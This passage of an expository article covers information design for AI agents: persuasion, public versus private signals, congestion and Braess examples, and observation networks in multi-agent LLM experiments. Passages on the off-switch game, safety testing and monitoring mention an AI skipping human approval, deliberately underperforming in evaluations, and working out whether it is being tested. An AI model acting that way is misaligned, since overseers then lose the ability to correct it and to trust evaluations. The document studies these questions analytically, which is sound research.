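The result also depends on the attacker being sure that the AI knows the defender's type. Suppose the AI learns it only 60% of the time, and the attacker knows this. Silence might now mean that the AI has nothing to report, so the attacker puts the chance of a strong defender at about 29%, which is high enough to make the minor attack his best choice. The defender's average payoff rises to 2.3, higher than without the AI. The attacker will still respond to silence with the minor attack as long as the AI learns the type no more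 than two-thirds of the time.

An AI that always knows the state can also stay silent safely in some games. Mattsson and colleagues describe one with four equally likely states. In two of them, a defender who knows the state can win whatever the attacker does, and in the other two, an attacker who knows the state can win whatever the defender does. The AI announces the states that favour the defender and keeps quiet about the others. The attacker can tell from the silence that the state is one of the two that favour him, but they call for opposite moves, so he still has to guess. The defender wins 75% of the time, compared with 50% under full disclosure, and the AI never has a reason to break its silence.

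Moving the conversation to a private channel doesn't always help. In another of their examples, the defender can guess which of two states has occurred or decline to guess, and a wrong guess gives her a very low payoff. Without the AI, she declines, the attacker prepares for that, and her payoff is 3. With an AI that can tell her the state in private, she guesses correctly. The attacker doesn't see the message, but he knows the AI can send it, so he prepares for a correct guess and her payoff falls to 2 in either state. By the same logic, rivals may treat an agent as briefed because its developer could have briefed it. The developer would then have to show that the channel is closed, for instance by letting an auditor inspect the agent's prompt and tools.

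### When agents don't know the policy

Persuasion also requires the agent to know what a signal means, which depends on how often the informer sends it in each state. In the single-agent investment example, the agent breaks even by following the recommendation if the informer says "invest" in half of the bad states. If the agent wrongly believes the figure is 60%, it stops following the recommendation and its investment rate drops from 75% to zero. The developer can leave a margin for error. If the developer recommends investment in only 40% of bad states, the agent invests 70% of the time and keeps doing so even if it overestimates the 40% figure by ten percentage points.

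Mistakes in the other direction hurt the agent. Suppose the developer recommends investment in 80% of bad states, while the agent believes the figure is 50% or less. The agent follows the recommendation and loses 0.15 per round on average. The theory rules this out because its agents always know the policy, but a developer that keeps its policy secret could exploit such a mistake.

The assumption is especially doubtful when the informer is itself an advanced AI system. Other agents may have only *black-box access* to it, meaning they can see its answers but not what produces them. They can estimate its policy from past answers, but an update to the system could make the estimate worthless. A published policy is not enough if the agents cannot check that the system follows it.

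Since agents are software, an informer could instead let them read its code. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency* lists research the foundation wants to fund, including work on how access to agents' source code affects cooperation. The list also includes scaling automated information design to language-model agents, so developers do not yet have a well-tested method ready to use.

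### When private recommendations leak

In the two-firm example with e = −0.2, the informer's best private policy is to tell both firms to invest whenever the state is good, and at most one of them when it is bad. If the firms share their recommendations, they can therefore infer the state and invest only when it is good. The probability that a given firm invests in the bad state then falls from 0.3 to 0, below the 0.25 that the informer could have achieved with a public policy.

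Pooling their recommendations benefits the firms at the informer's expense. Each firm expected a profit of zero when it followed its private recommendation, and pooling raises this to ½ × 0.3 = 0.15. But the firms can't achieve this just by asking each other what they were told, because a firm told to invest would do better to claim that it was told to stay out. In the good state, the other firm would then believe that the state was bad and stay out, and the firm that lied would earn 0.5 by investing alone instead of 0.3 by investing together. A shared memory or common log is a greater threat to the informer because it exposes both recommendations without requiring either agent to be honest.

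Private signals remain useful when the risk of leakage is small. Suppose the firms sometimes see each other's recommendations and always know when this has happened. A leak in one case in ten reduces the average probability of investment in the bad state from 0.3 to 0.27, which is still more than the public policy achieves. The public policy does better if leaks occur in more than one case in six. Later experiments measure how readily language-model agents leak what they know.

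### When each agent has its own developer

Rival developers may each inform their own agent even though all of them would be better off if none did. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure. A player who finds it alone gets all of it, and otherwise they split it equally. If neither player knows where the treasure is, each expects half of it. If only one knows, that player expects three-quarters. If both know, each gets half again.

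Suppose each player has a different developer, and finding out where the treasure is costs a developer 0.1. Informing its player raises a developer's share by 0.25 whatever the other developer does, so both pay. Each ends up with 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it would get if neither paid. At any cost below 0.25, both still pay and end up worse off, because the information only moves the treasure from one side to the other.

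Developers can both lose by informing their agents, even when the information is free. In the harvest example, a developer that secretly gives its agent the forecast raises that agent's expected utility from 7.07 to 8.54. If both developers do this, the agent with the lucky farm always refuses to pool the crop, and each agent's expected utility falls to 5. Neither developer can then gain by being the only one to withhold the forecast, since its agent would still face an informed partner.

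The farms' problem comes from secrecy. If everyone could see which agents had the forecast, giving it to one of them would end the pooling immediately and bring both farms down to 5, so neither developer would do it. In the treasure hunt, openness changes nothing, because a player who doesn't know the place can only guess. A rule that made developers publish what they tell their agents would therefore protect the farms' agreement but not stop the race for the treasure. A user can also benefit from competition when several informed agents are trying to advise them.

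### More information and less deference

A developer also decides how much an agent and its human overseer know. If the two want exactly the same thing, extra information cannot reduce what they achieve together, but it can change which of them makes the decisions.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study an AI that can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The AI and the human share one payoff, and each may know something the other doesn't. They derive a version of Blackwell's theorem for this team. When both players play optimally, one arrangement of information is at least as good as another in every such game if and only if the first can be turned into the second by adding noise separately to what each player sees. The two sources of noise may depend on a shared coin toss.

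In one example, the AI has code that would delete some files for the human. The AI can see whether the code is type A or type B, and the human can see which version of the operating system she has. The table shows the shared payoff from running the code in each of the six combinations, which are equally likely. Not running it gives 0.

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
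| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI always to ask and for her to approve only on version 2.0, which gives them an average payoff of 1. If she can see the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run type A without asking and to ask only about type B, which she approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The average payoff rises to 1.33, and the AI asks half as often.

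The AI asks less often because the human can learn from whether it asks. When it asks only about type B, the human knows which type she is approving and can block the one disastrous combination. If it always asked, she would have to turn down both types on version 1.0, and the average payoff would be only 1.17.

The opposite measures can backfire too. The AI may defer less when it has less information or when it can choose from more possible messages to send the human. In an extreme case, adding one possible message changes the AI from always deferring to almost never deferring. Always deferring is certain to be optimal only if the human already knows everything relevant that the AI knows, or if the AI can pass on everything it has seen.

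The AI skips the human only when that raises the payoff they share, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in a model may not capture everything the human cares about. If it doesn't, her chance to say no has value that the model leaves out. Their results assume that there is a single round, that the human is rational and that asking does not itself lower the payoff. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also find that a human who draws no conclusions from the AI's decision to ask can do worse when she learns more, which is an exception to the rule that information never lowers the payoff.

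### Telling agents less

A developer that withholds a fact does not have to worry about the agent leaking it. Withholding also makes the agent easier to steer, since every extra detail adds an obedience constraint. Some safety tests only work if the agent doesn't know it is being tested.

Tian's analysis adds a reason that concerns monitoring. A developer never does worse by monitoring its agents more closely if it commits to its policy in advance and can ignore the results at no cost. But revealing all the results may not be best, because they can affect which permissions an agent gets later. Disclosure may then change whether an agent gains by obeying or by deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. Tian uses the same kind of investment problem as above to prove that full disclosure can be suboptimal.

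That proof covers only the developer's benefit. In the single-agent example, the agent earns on average 0.25 if it learns the state, but nothing under the 75% policy. If the agent works for a customer, the developer makes that customer worse off by withholding information. The agent may also need the fact to do its job, as a buyer's agent needs to know the highest price the buyer will pay.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists models' limited knowledge of themselves among the causes of most foreseeable cases of unsafe or insufficiently beneficial behaviour. Anthropic also hopes that future models will look back on the document as an honest attempt to help Claude understand its situation and the company's motives. This hope suggests telling models more, but it is weaker than commitment in the theory, under which the company would decide in advance what to tell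 a model in each situation.

Withholding a fact under a known policy is also different from lying. The agent in the investment example knows that it will hear "invest" in some bad states and takes this into account. A false system prompt works only on an agent that doesn't expect one, and an agent that expects false prompts will discount true ones. Realistic safety tests pose this problem even for an honest developer. The developer could announce that it tells its agents the truth except during tests, but an agent that receives an unusual message would still have to work out whether it was being tested.

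## Public and private information in coordination and congestion

For the two investing firms, the better type of signal, public or private, was whichever produced more investment. An informer that cares only about its agents' welfare must also choose between the two. Agents that want to match each other can rely too heavily on a public announcement, and agents that want to avoid each other can all respond to it by going to the same place.

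### Matching the state and one another

Suppose many AI agents each publish a forecast of next year's demand for a product. Each agent's pay depends partly on its accuracy and partly on a contest in which agents with forecasts close to everyone else's win money from those with forecasts further away. Morris and Shin (2002) analyse a game of this kind in *Social Value of Public Information*. They base it on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investors to people guessing the winner of a beauty contest.

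Let θ be the state, in this case the true level of demand, and let r be the weight on matching the others, between 0 and 1. An agent's best forecast is then

(1 − r) × its estimate of θ + r × its estimate of the average forecast.

Every agent sees a public signal y and its own private signal x<sub>i</sub>. Each signal equals θ plus an independent random error. The *precision* of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. We write a for the public signal's precision and b for each private signal's. An agent that cared only about accuracy would weight the signals by their precision and forecast θ as (ay + bx<sub>i</sub>) / (a + b).

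To estimate the average forecast, the agent has to consider how the others use their signals. Suppose each of them puts weight k on its private signal and 1 − k on the public one. In a large group the private errors cancel out, so the average forecast is kθ + (1 − k)y. The agent already knows y, and its own best forecast therefore puts a weight of (1 − r + rk) × b / (a + b) on its private signal. In equilibrium this weight must also equal k, which gives

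k = b(1 − r) / [a + b(1 − r)].

Each agent thus treats its private signal as if its precision were b(1 − r), which is a quarter of the true precision when r = 0.75.

The agents are not making a mistake. Suppose the two signals are equally precise, the public one is 0, and an agent's private one is 100. The agent's best estimate of the state is 50. It expects the others' private signals to average 50 too, so it expects their estimates to average 25. By the same reasoning, it expects them to think that the average estimate is 12.5. Each further step brings the expected estimate closer to the public signal. With r = 0.75, the agent forecasts 20.

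### When an announcement does harm

The contest only moves money between agents, so Morris and Shin measure welfare by accuracy alone. The expected squared error of a forecast is k²/b from the private signal plus (1 − k)²/a from the public one. With the equilibrium value of k, the total is

[a + b(1 − r)²] / [a + b(1 − r)]².

The table shows the results for r = 0.75 and b = 10. The last column gives the loss if the agents weighted both signals by their true precision.

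| Public precision (a) | Weight on the public signal | Expected loss | Loss with accurate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no announcement) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.133 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.068 | 0.050 |

At a = 1, the announcement would reduce the loss if the agents gave it a weight of 0.09. They give it about three times that weight, and its error alone accounts for 0.082 of the 0.133 loss. An agent that corrected its own weights would be more accurate but would lose more in the contest.

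The harm requires both kinds of information. If the agents have no private signals, the loss is 1/a, and a more precise announcement always helps. More precise private signals always help too. Morris and Shin add that if agents have to pay for private information, an announcement gives them less reason to buy it.

An announcement can do more harm to an informer that uses only the average forecast, perhaps to decide how much of a product to make. Without an announcement, the private errors cancel out and the average of a very large group is almost exactly right, but an announcement of precision 1 gives the average an expected squared error of 0.082. This comparison assumes that the agents' private errors are independent. Agents that run on the same language model may make the same mistakes, and those don't cancel out.

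### How precise an announcement has to be

Many readers took Morris and Shin's result as a warning to central banks against saying too much. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that their own model mostly supports openness. Making the announcement slightly more precise increases the loss only if

a/b < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The right-hand side is positive only when r is above ½, and it peaks at ⅛ when r = 0.75. A small improvement in the announcement can therefore do harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as the announcement. Svensson thinks this is very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on economic data than any single firm does.

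The factor of eight applies to improving an existing announcement. The threshold is higher for an informer choosing between an announcement and silence. The announcement then does harm whenever a/b is below 2r − 1, so when r = 0.75 it has to be at least half as precise as the private signals to avoid this. At a = 2.5, the loss is 0.125. A slightly more precise announcement would reduce the loss, but silence would still be better. Svensson also derives this second threshold, and points out that an announcement as precise as the private signals always beats silence and that complete silence is unrealistic because some public information always exists.

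Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, welcomed the comment as opening a debate about how large the effect is in practice. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, added to the model a central bank's ability to act on its information directly by changing its policy. This addition considerably strengthened the original case for caution.

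Whether a public announcement helps AI agents depends largely on who has the better data. A platform that pools records from thousands of agents is in a similar position to Svensson's central bank. A developer whose information dates from training may know much less than agents with a live data feed, and a rough estimate announced to such agents could fall in the harmful range. The informer may also be able to limit the audience. Svensson cites work by Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann in which, under certain conditions, more public information raises welfare if only some of the agents receive it.

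### When matching is useful in itself

Morris and Shin's result also depends on the assumption that matching actions has no value to the group as a whole. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, treat this as one case among many. They compare the degree of alignment agents want with the degree that would be best for the group, given the information it has. Public information can do harm when agents want more alignment than is best for the group.

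Suppose the forecasts feed into a shared production schedule, and mismatches cause real delays. Each agent now loses (1 − r) times its squared error plus r times its squared distance from the average forecast, and nobody gains what it loses. Its best forecast is the same as before, so k doesn't change. But the expected loss per agent is now

k²/b + (1 − r)(1 − k)²/a,

and the equilibrium value of k is exactly the one that makes this as small as possible. With r = 0.75 and b = 10, the loss falls from 0.100 without an announcement to 0.071 at a = 1 and 0.020 at a = 10. The agents behave identically in the two cases, so an informer can't tell whether an announcement is harmful just by seeing how much they rely on it. It has to know whether their agreement is useful to anyone.

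Angeletos and Pavan also find that agents respond more to public information when their actions are complements, which makes the group move together, and more to private information when their actions are substitutes, which makes their actions vary more. Morris and Shin reach a similar conclusion about substitutes. Each agent gives its private signal extra weight because the others can't see that signal and so can't crowd into the same action in response to it.

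### Two roads

Traffic is the standard example of substitutes. Suppose many drivers each choose between two roads. Road A always takes 1 unit of time. Road B takes x units in the good state, where x is the share of drivers on it, and x + 2 units in the bad state, perhaps because of an accident. The two states are equally likely.

If the informer reveals the state, everyone takes A in the bad state. In the good state, B has a lower cost than A as long as anyone is still on A, so everyone ends up on B at a cost of 1. If the informer says nothing, B's average cost is x + 1, so everyone takes A, also at a cost of 1. The average cost is 1 under both policies.

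No other public signal does better, because after any announcement all the drivers share the same belief about the state. If they expect B to be faster than A, drivers switch to B until it no longer is. Otherwise they all stay on A. Everyone's expected travel time is 1 in both cases.

The best outcome in the good state is for half the drivers to take each road. The cost is then 0.5 for drivers on B and 1 for drivers on A, for an average of 0.75. The informer can achieve this by privately telling a randomly chosen half of the drivers to take B and the rest to take A. In the bad state, it tells everyone to take A. The average cost over the two states is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 1 = 0.875.

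Both groups obey:

- A driver told to take B knows that the state is good. B costs 0.5 and A costs 1, so the driver takes B.
- A driver told to take A always gets this message in the bad state and gets it half the time in the good one, so the chance that the state is good is ⅓. Switching to B would cost ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 2 = 1.5 on average, so the driver stays on A.

The informer doesn't even need commitment in this case. Its policy gives the lowest possible cost in every state, so it has no reason to deviate once it learns the state. The informer in the investment example, by contrast, was tempted to recommend investment every time.

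It does need to keep the messages private, because a driver told to take A would save 0.5 by finding out that the state is good and switching to B. A small leak raises the average cost only slightly. If a fifth of these drivers find out and switch, the share on B rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the average cost over both states rises from 0.875 to 0.88. If all of them do, the average cost returns to 1.

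### Why uncertainty helps the informer

In *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, Das, Kamenica and Mirka apply Bayesian persuasion to traffic and show that giving drivers partial information can reduce congestion. In *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023) study private route recommendations on general road networks. They find that an informer can achieve the best traffic pattern more easily when road conditions vary more.

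The two roads show why. Suppose the bad state adds d, rather than 2, to the cost of B. A driver told to take A then expects B to cost ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × d, which is at least 1 only if d is 1.25 or more. If d is smaller, some drivers told to take A will ignore the message. The possibility of a bad accident keeps enough drivers on A in the good state. At d = 0, the informer has nothing to reveal, and everyone takes B at a cost of 1, even though an even split would cost 0.75 on average.

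Cianfanelli and colleagues also prove that each policy leads to only one equilibrium pattern of traffic, because extra traffic always makes a road slower. Unlike with complements, the informer therefore doesn't have to worry about drivers settling on a worse equilibrium. But the problem is no longer a linear programme. The share of drivers told to take a road affects both what they infer about the state from the message and how slow the road becomes, so the obedience constraints contain products of these shares. With two parallel roads whose travel times increase linearly with traffic, the problem is still *convex*, meaning that any policy that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall. On larger networks it may not be convex.

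Navigation apps make it practical to send drivers private messages. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) contrasts public road signs with recommendations that a planner sends to each driver's device.

### When a few companies control the traffic

All these calculations assume that each driver has a negligible effect on traffic and ignores the delay it causes others. AI agents may be less independent, since one company can run a large fleet of them and tell them to minimise the fleet's total cost.

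If one company runs every vehicle on the two roads, it wants to know the state so that it can split its fleet evenly when the state is good. Full disclosure then gives the lowest possible average cost, 0.875. Two companies with half the vehicles each together put two-thirds of the traffic on B in the good state, because each counts the delay to its own vehicles but not to its rival's. This raises the average cost under full disclosure to 0.889. With ten equal companies it is 0.959, and it approaches 1 as the number of companies grows. Public disclosure is much less harmful when a few companies control most of the traffic, although in a market the same concentration would raise concerns about collusion.

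### Sharing what one driver discovers

Sometimes no informer knows the state until an agent has tried the road. Suppose nobody is using B, and B charges a toll of 0.1. A single driver who tries it today expects to pay 1.1 instead of 1. Suppose also that the state lasts until tomorrow and only this driver learns it. If the state is good, tomorrow's trip costs only the toll and saves 0.9. The state is good half the time, so the driver expects to gain 0.45 tomorrow for an extra 0.1 today.

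If an app reports the discovery to everyone, other drivers move to B until it costs 1 including the toll. The explorer then saves nothing tomorrow and has no reason to try the road. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (2020) finds the same problem in a model with two rounds. For some parameter values, agents try the risky road if only the explorer learns its condition, but not if everyone learns it. The informer has to leave explorers enough of an advantage to make exploring worthwhile.

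### Telling drivers about more roads

Drivers may also not know which routes exist. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) ask whether drivers who learn about an extra road can end up with longer journeys themselves. The title refers to the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can slow everyone down.

In one of their examples, rescaled to minutes and thousands of drivers, drivers can take a highway for the whole trip or a slower route through a town at the halfway point. Those who go through the town choose between two roads for each half of the trip. In the table, x is the number of drivers on a road, in thousands.

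| Road | Part of the trip | Minutes | Who knows it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Whole trip | 10x | Both groups |
| Bridge | First half | 5x | Group 2 |
| Tunnel | First half | 10x + 7.5 | Group 1 |
| Main street | Second half | 13⅓x | Group 1 |
| Ring road | Second half | 20 | Group 2 |

Group 1 has 3,250 drivers and group 2 has 1,000. In equilibrium, 2,500 drivers from group 1 take the highway and the other 750 take the tunnel and main street. All of group 2 takes the bridge and the ring road. Every trip takes 25 minutes.

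An app now tells group 1 about the bridge. The drivers in group 1 abandon the tunnel, and 1,500 of them take the bridge and main street. This slows traffic on the bridge, so group 2 moves to the highway, where it joins the remaining 1,750 drivers from group 1. Every trip takes 27.5 minutes, which leaves all drivers worse off, including those who received the information.

Drivers lose time because the change moves traffic off the ring road, which never gets slower however many people use it. Group 2 used to take that road, but now nobody does, and main street carries twice as many drivers. A single driver in group 1 can't recover the lost time by avoiding the bridge, because the tunnel and main street now take 27.5 minutes as well.

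Acemoglu and colleagues identify the networks that avoid this paradox whatever the travel times and whatever drivers know. Such a network consists of one or more sections joined end to end, and within each section every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. Two parallel roads meet this condition, but the town doesn't because each of its four roads belongs to two routes. On any network that fails the condition, some combination of travel times produces the paradox. Few real networks meet it, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice.

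If everyone else already knows every road and the app shows the last group all of them, the paradox is impossible in a larger class of networks, namely those where no two routes use the same road in opposite directions. The example with the town is in this class, so the paradox could not have happened there if group 2 had known every road and the app had shown group 1 all of them.

If travel times rise linearly with traffic, total travel time in equilibrium is at most a third above the lowest total a planner could achieve using the routes each group knows. The same limit applies when everyone knows every road. Roads A and B reach this limit in the good state under full disclosure, where the average travel time is 1 instead of 0.75. The increase can be larger for a particular group. In one example, a group's trips take twice as long as they would under the planner's best arrangement.

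The same mathematics covers other networks with congestion, such as communication networks, so it could also apply to AI agents that send jobs through shared servers. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open how often travel times combine in a way that causes the paradox, and whether it can be found on real roads.

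## Letting agents see one another's past actions

A public order book, a shared log or a list of recent bids can show agents in a shared environment what other agents have done. The *observation network* describes which agents can see which others' past actions. An operator can often change this network even when it can't change the agents' payoffs or stop them from dealing with each other.

Letting agents see one another's past actions can help or hurt, depending on how they respond to what they see. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, then choose again, and succeed if their second choices match. Agent 1 always repeats its first choice. If agent 2 sees nothing, it also repeats its own choice, and they match half the time. If agent 2 sees agent 1's first choice and copies it, they always match, but if it does the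 opposite, they never do. In all three cases, each agent picks 1 half the time in each round, so these averages can't show whether disclosure would help or hurt.

### An equation for imitation

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, use the term *behavioural coupling* for the way observation makes agents' choices depend on one another. They describe it with a standard model of imitation. An agent's next action is a weighted average of its own last action, the average last action of the peers it watches, and a target towards which the game's feedback pushes it. For all the agents at once, this is

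a<sup>t+1</sup> = ηθ\***1** + [(1 − η − κ)I + κM]a<sup>t</sup>,

where a<sup>t</sup> lists the agents' actions in round t, κ is the strength of imitation, η is the strength of feedback and θ\* is the target. The matrix M averages over the peers each agent watches, the identity matrix I keeps the agent's own action, and **1** is a column of ones that gives every agent the same target.

Suppose an agent guessed 30 in the last round, its peers guessed 40 on average, and the target is 25. With κ = 0.3 and η = 0.2, its next guess is 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 25 = 32. Without imitation, it would have guessed 29. The agent moves away from the target because its peers guessed too high. If their average had been closer to the target than its own guess, seeing their guesses would have helped.

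### Ten agents in six games

Ilami and Heydari tested the idea on ten identical agents running on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight language model. The agents played six games for 20 rounds each and could not send messages. Every agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last round, such as the total in a shared pool. Each observation link let one agent also see another's past actions, but not its payoffs.

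Ten agents can have up to 90 such links. The experiment compared 0, 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 and 90 links, placed at random after the first round. The network then stayed fixed, whereas a trained governor could keep choosing which history to show each agent. There were 12 runs for each combination of game and network, and 1,080 in all, including later comparisons of network shape and timing.

In the table, welfare is the sum of all the agents' payoffs over the game, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The last column gives the rank correlation between welfare and the number of links, which is positive if welfare tends to be higher when there are more links.

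| Game | An agent's choice in each round | Welfare, 0 links | Welfare, 90 links | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Take a safe 10, or pay 8 to try an option that turns out to be worth 24 | 1823 | 2031 | +0.89 |
| Guessing | Pick a number from 0 to 50; the ten numbers should add up to a hidden target | −8640 | −5665 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt | Take a sure 12, or join a hunt that pays 20 if all ten join and 0 otherwise | 2082 | 2408 | +0.06 |
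| Public goods | Give 0 to 20 tokens to a pool that is multiplied by 5 and shared equally | 9299 | 5514 | −0.60 |
| Threshold | Give 0 to 20 tokens to a project that pays the group 400 a round once gifts total 800 | 3628 | 2793 | −0.24 |
| Bar | Stay at home for 1, or go out for 10 if fewer than seven go and −2 otherwise | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

More observation tended to raise welfare in the discovery and guessing games. With all 90 links, the agents in the discovery game came close to the 2053 they would have earned if everyone had chosen the better option from the start. In the guessing game, the average miss fell from about 67 to about 44. Welfare in the stag hunt showed no significant trend.

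Ilami and Heydari attribute the difference between the games to *alignment*, meaning whether the behaviour that attracts an individual agent also serves the group. Copying a peer that tries the better option benefits everyone. In the public-goods game, each token returns 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the agent that gives it, so every agent is tempted to keep its tokens and benefit from the others' gifts. The group did best in this game with no links. The payoffs imply an average gift, weighted toward early rounds, of about 13 tokens with no links and about 6 with all 90.

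The imitation equation cannot explain this drop by itself. If every agent watches every other, the imitation terms cancel when the equation is summed over all ten agents, so κ does not affect the average action. Welfare in the public-goods game depends only on the total given, so imitation would bring the gifts closer together without lowering welfare. The agents must have responded in a way the equation leaves out, perhaps by copying low gifts more readily than high ones. Ilami and Heydari call the equation a caricature and treat the direction in which behaviour spreads as a question for experiment.

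The study also checked directly whether agents responded to the peers they observed. The analysis related the change in each agent's action in each round to the last actions of the peers it observed, the last actions of the other agents, and its own last action. In the public-goods game, the change in an agent's gift was 0.38 tokens higher for each extra token its observed peers had given on average. The response to observed peers was positive in five games and strongest in the stag hunt.

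In the bar game it was negative, because agents avoided doing what the peers they watched had just done. Avoidance can still cause crowding. If all the agents see a full bar, they may all stay at home, find that it was empty, and all go out the next time. Even with no links, the group earned only 192, compared with the average of about 510 it would have earned if each agent had decided by coin toss every round. With all 90 links, it earned slightly less than the 128 it would have earned if nobody had ever gone out.

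### Two effects in the threshold game

As links were added, welfare in the threshold game fell from 3628 with no links to 3057 with 40, rose to 3572 with 70, and fell to 2793 with 90. Ilami and Heydari explain this by two opposing effects. An agent that sees others giving little may also give little, since it will share any reward whether or not it contributed. But contributions are wasted if the group never reaches the threshold, so an agent that sees others giving may decide that the threshold is within reach and give more. On their account, free-riding spreads first, coordination offsets it at around 55 to 70 links, and free-riding dominates again when every agent sees every other.

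This explanation came after the results, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. Welfare also varied much more from run to run in the middle of the range than elsewhere. When Ilami and Heydari arranged 40 links in four deliberate shapes, average welfare ranged from 3110 to 3567, compared with 3057 for random links. The dip at 40 links may therefore depend partly on which links the agents happened to get.

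### Four ways to arrange 40 links

All four network shapes have the same number of links. In a *hub* network, a few agents have many more links than the rest. In a *regular* network, every agent has the same number. An *expander* connects the whole group well enough that behaviour can travel quickly between any two agents. A *barbell* has two tightly connected clusters joined by a single link.

| Network | Public goods | Threshold | Bar |
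|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 8870 | 3567 | 163 |
| Regular | 8761 | 3135 | 124 |
| Expander | 8032 | 3425 | 151 |
| Barbell | 6189 | 3110 | 110 |

The barbell network had the lowest average welfare in all three games, and the hub had the highest. The barbell's average was 30% lower than the hub's in the public-goods game, 13% lower in the threshold game and 33% lower in the bar game. It was far behind all the other networks only in the public-goods game. In the threshold game it was 25 points below the regular network, well within the margin of error. The network's shape made little difference in the discovery game and no significant difference in the guessing game or the stag hunt.

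Behaviour spreads slowly across a barbell as a whole. Its *spectral gap*, a measure of how quickly repeated averaging evens out differences, is 0.07, compared with 0.34 to 0.44 for the other shapes. With κ = 0.5 and no feedback, a difference between the two clusters shrinks by about 3.5% a round, so about half of it remains at the end of the game. In the expander, even the most persistent differences shrink by about 20% a round and halve in roughly three rounds.

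According to Ilami and Heydari, the barbell slows spreading only between the clusters, so it may not help even when the behaviour that spreads is harmful. Agents within a cluster nearly all watch one another, so low giving can quickly become normal there, and examples of higher giving in the other cluster can reach them only over the bridge. In the bar game, the members of a cluster see much the same record and can all react to it in the same way.

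Ilami and Heydari's explanation is plausible. They say the bridge deprives each cluster of information about the whole group, but every agent gets the anonymous group summary each round, regardless of its links. Their four shapes also differ in several ways at once. The barbell has both the most clustering and the smallest spectral gap, so the experiment can't show which feature causes the harm.

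The result is the opposite of what one would expect from evolutionary models of cooperation. In those models, clustered cooperators help one another, earn more than the free-riders around them, and so survive or attract imitators. The language-model agents faced no such selection, and they could not tell which peer was most successful and copy it because the links did not show payoffs.

Ilami and Heydari also varied when agents got their links while keeping the total amount of observation the same. In the bar game, agents earned less when most of the links came late than when the number of links stayed constant. But no difference between early and late disclosure in any game remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

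### How far the pattern reaches

Some of the evidence within single games is strong. The public-goods result comes from 84 runs at seven levels of observation, and a trend this clear would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The claim that alignment determines whether observation helps has much weaker support, because it is based on comparing only three games with three others.

All three correlations in the aligned games are higher than all three in the misaligned games. Only one of the 20 ways to divide six games into two groups of three puts the three highest correlations in the aligned group, so the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20, or 0.05. That is the lowest value the test can give with so few games. The result also depends on how the games are labelled. The threshold game was counted as misaligned, but it is partly a coordination game. If it had been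 counted as aligned, the probability would have been 1 in 15, and the aligned group would have included a game in which more links tended to lower welfare. The stag hunt adds little evidence because its correlation is close to zero, and the bar game is the only one about crowding.

Ilami and Heydari adjusted the payoffs and thresholds in pilot runs so that information could change the outcome, then fixed them before the main experiment. This makes effects easier to detect, but their size may differ in games that haven't been tuned this way. In the bar game, they also told agents in the prompt that going out was usually the better choice. Above all, every agent ran on the same small model, and Ilami and Heydari describe their finding as a regularity in one population of agents rather than a law.

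A related theory supports part of the pattern. *The Architecture of Illusion* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) models agents that see only a biased sample of the group and therefore overestimate how deeply their opponents reason. In this model, coordination games need wide visibility for stable results. In other games with strategic complements, restricting what agents see can increase their total effort, which may or may not benefit them.

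### What happens with other models

The closest comparison gives the opposite result for public goods. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 in a ten-round game. In some sessions, the agents saw only the group's average contribution, and in others they saw what each agent gave. The share of wealth that agents contributed fell by about 3 percentage points a round in the baseline, and showing individual contributions roughly offset that decline.

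Higher initial generosity doesn't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues' agents started by giving about 55% of their wealth in the baseline, while the qwen agents gave an average of about 65% of their tokens when they had no links. But the studies used different models, and only Hu and colleagues let wealth build up from round to round. Two-thirds of their sessions also included one or two programmed agents that always gave everything, so the other agents could see a generous example in the public records. There were only three runs for each combination of conditions.

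Visible behaviour can support cooperation if agents use it to punish free-riders. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies a repeated game in which one agent can give up c so that another gains b. It shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, even if agents learn about past behaviour only from public messages, provided that they value the next round at least c/b times as much as the current one. For example, if the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 2, agents must value the next round at least half as much as the current one. Under this condition, an agent that refuses to give loses at least as much in later rounds as it saves now. Punishment is less targeted in a public-goods game, because an agent that gives less to punish one free-rider also hurts everyone else.

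Since agents may copy a free-rider or punish it, an operator has to test the agents it plans to use. Asking the underlying model what would happen is a poor substitute. Zheng and colleagues used 30 classic social experiments to compare models' predictions about people with the behavior of simulated participants running on those models. The best score for predicting the direction of an effect was 0.847, but the best score for reproducing it in simulation was 0.453.

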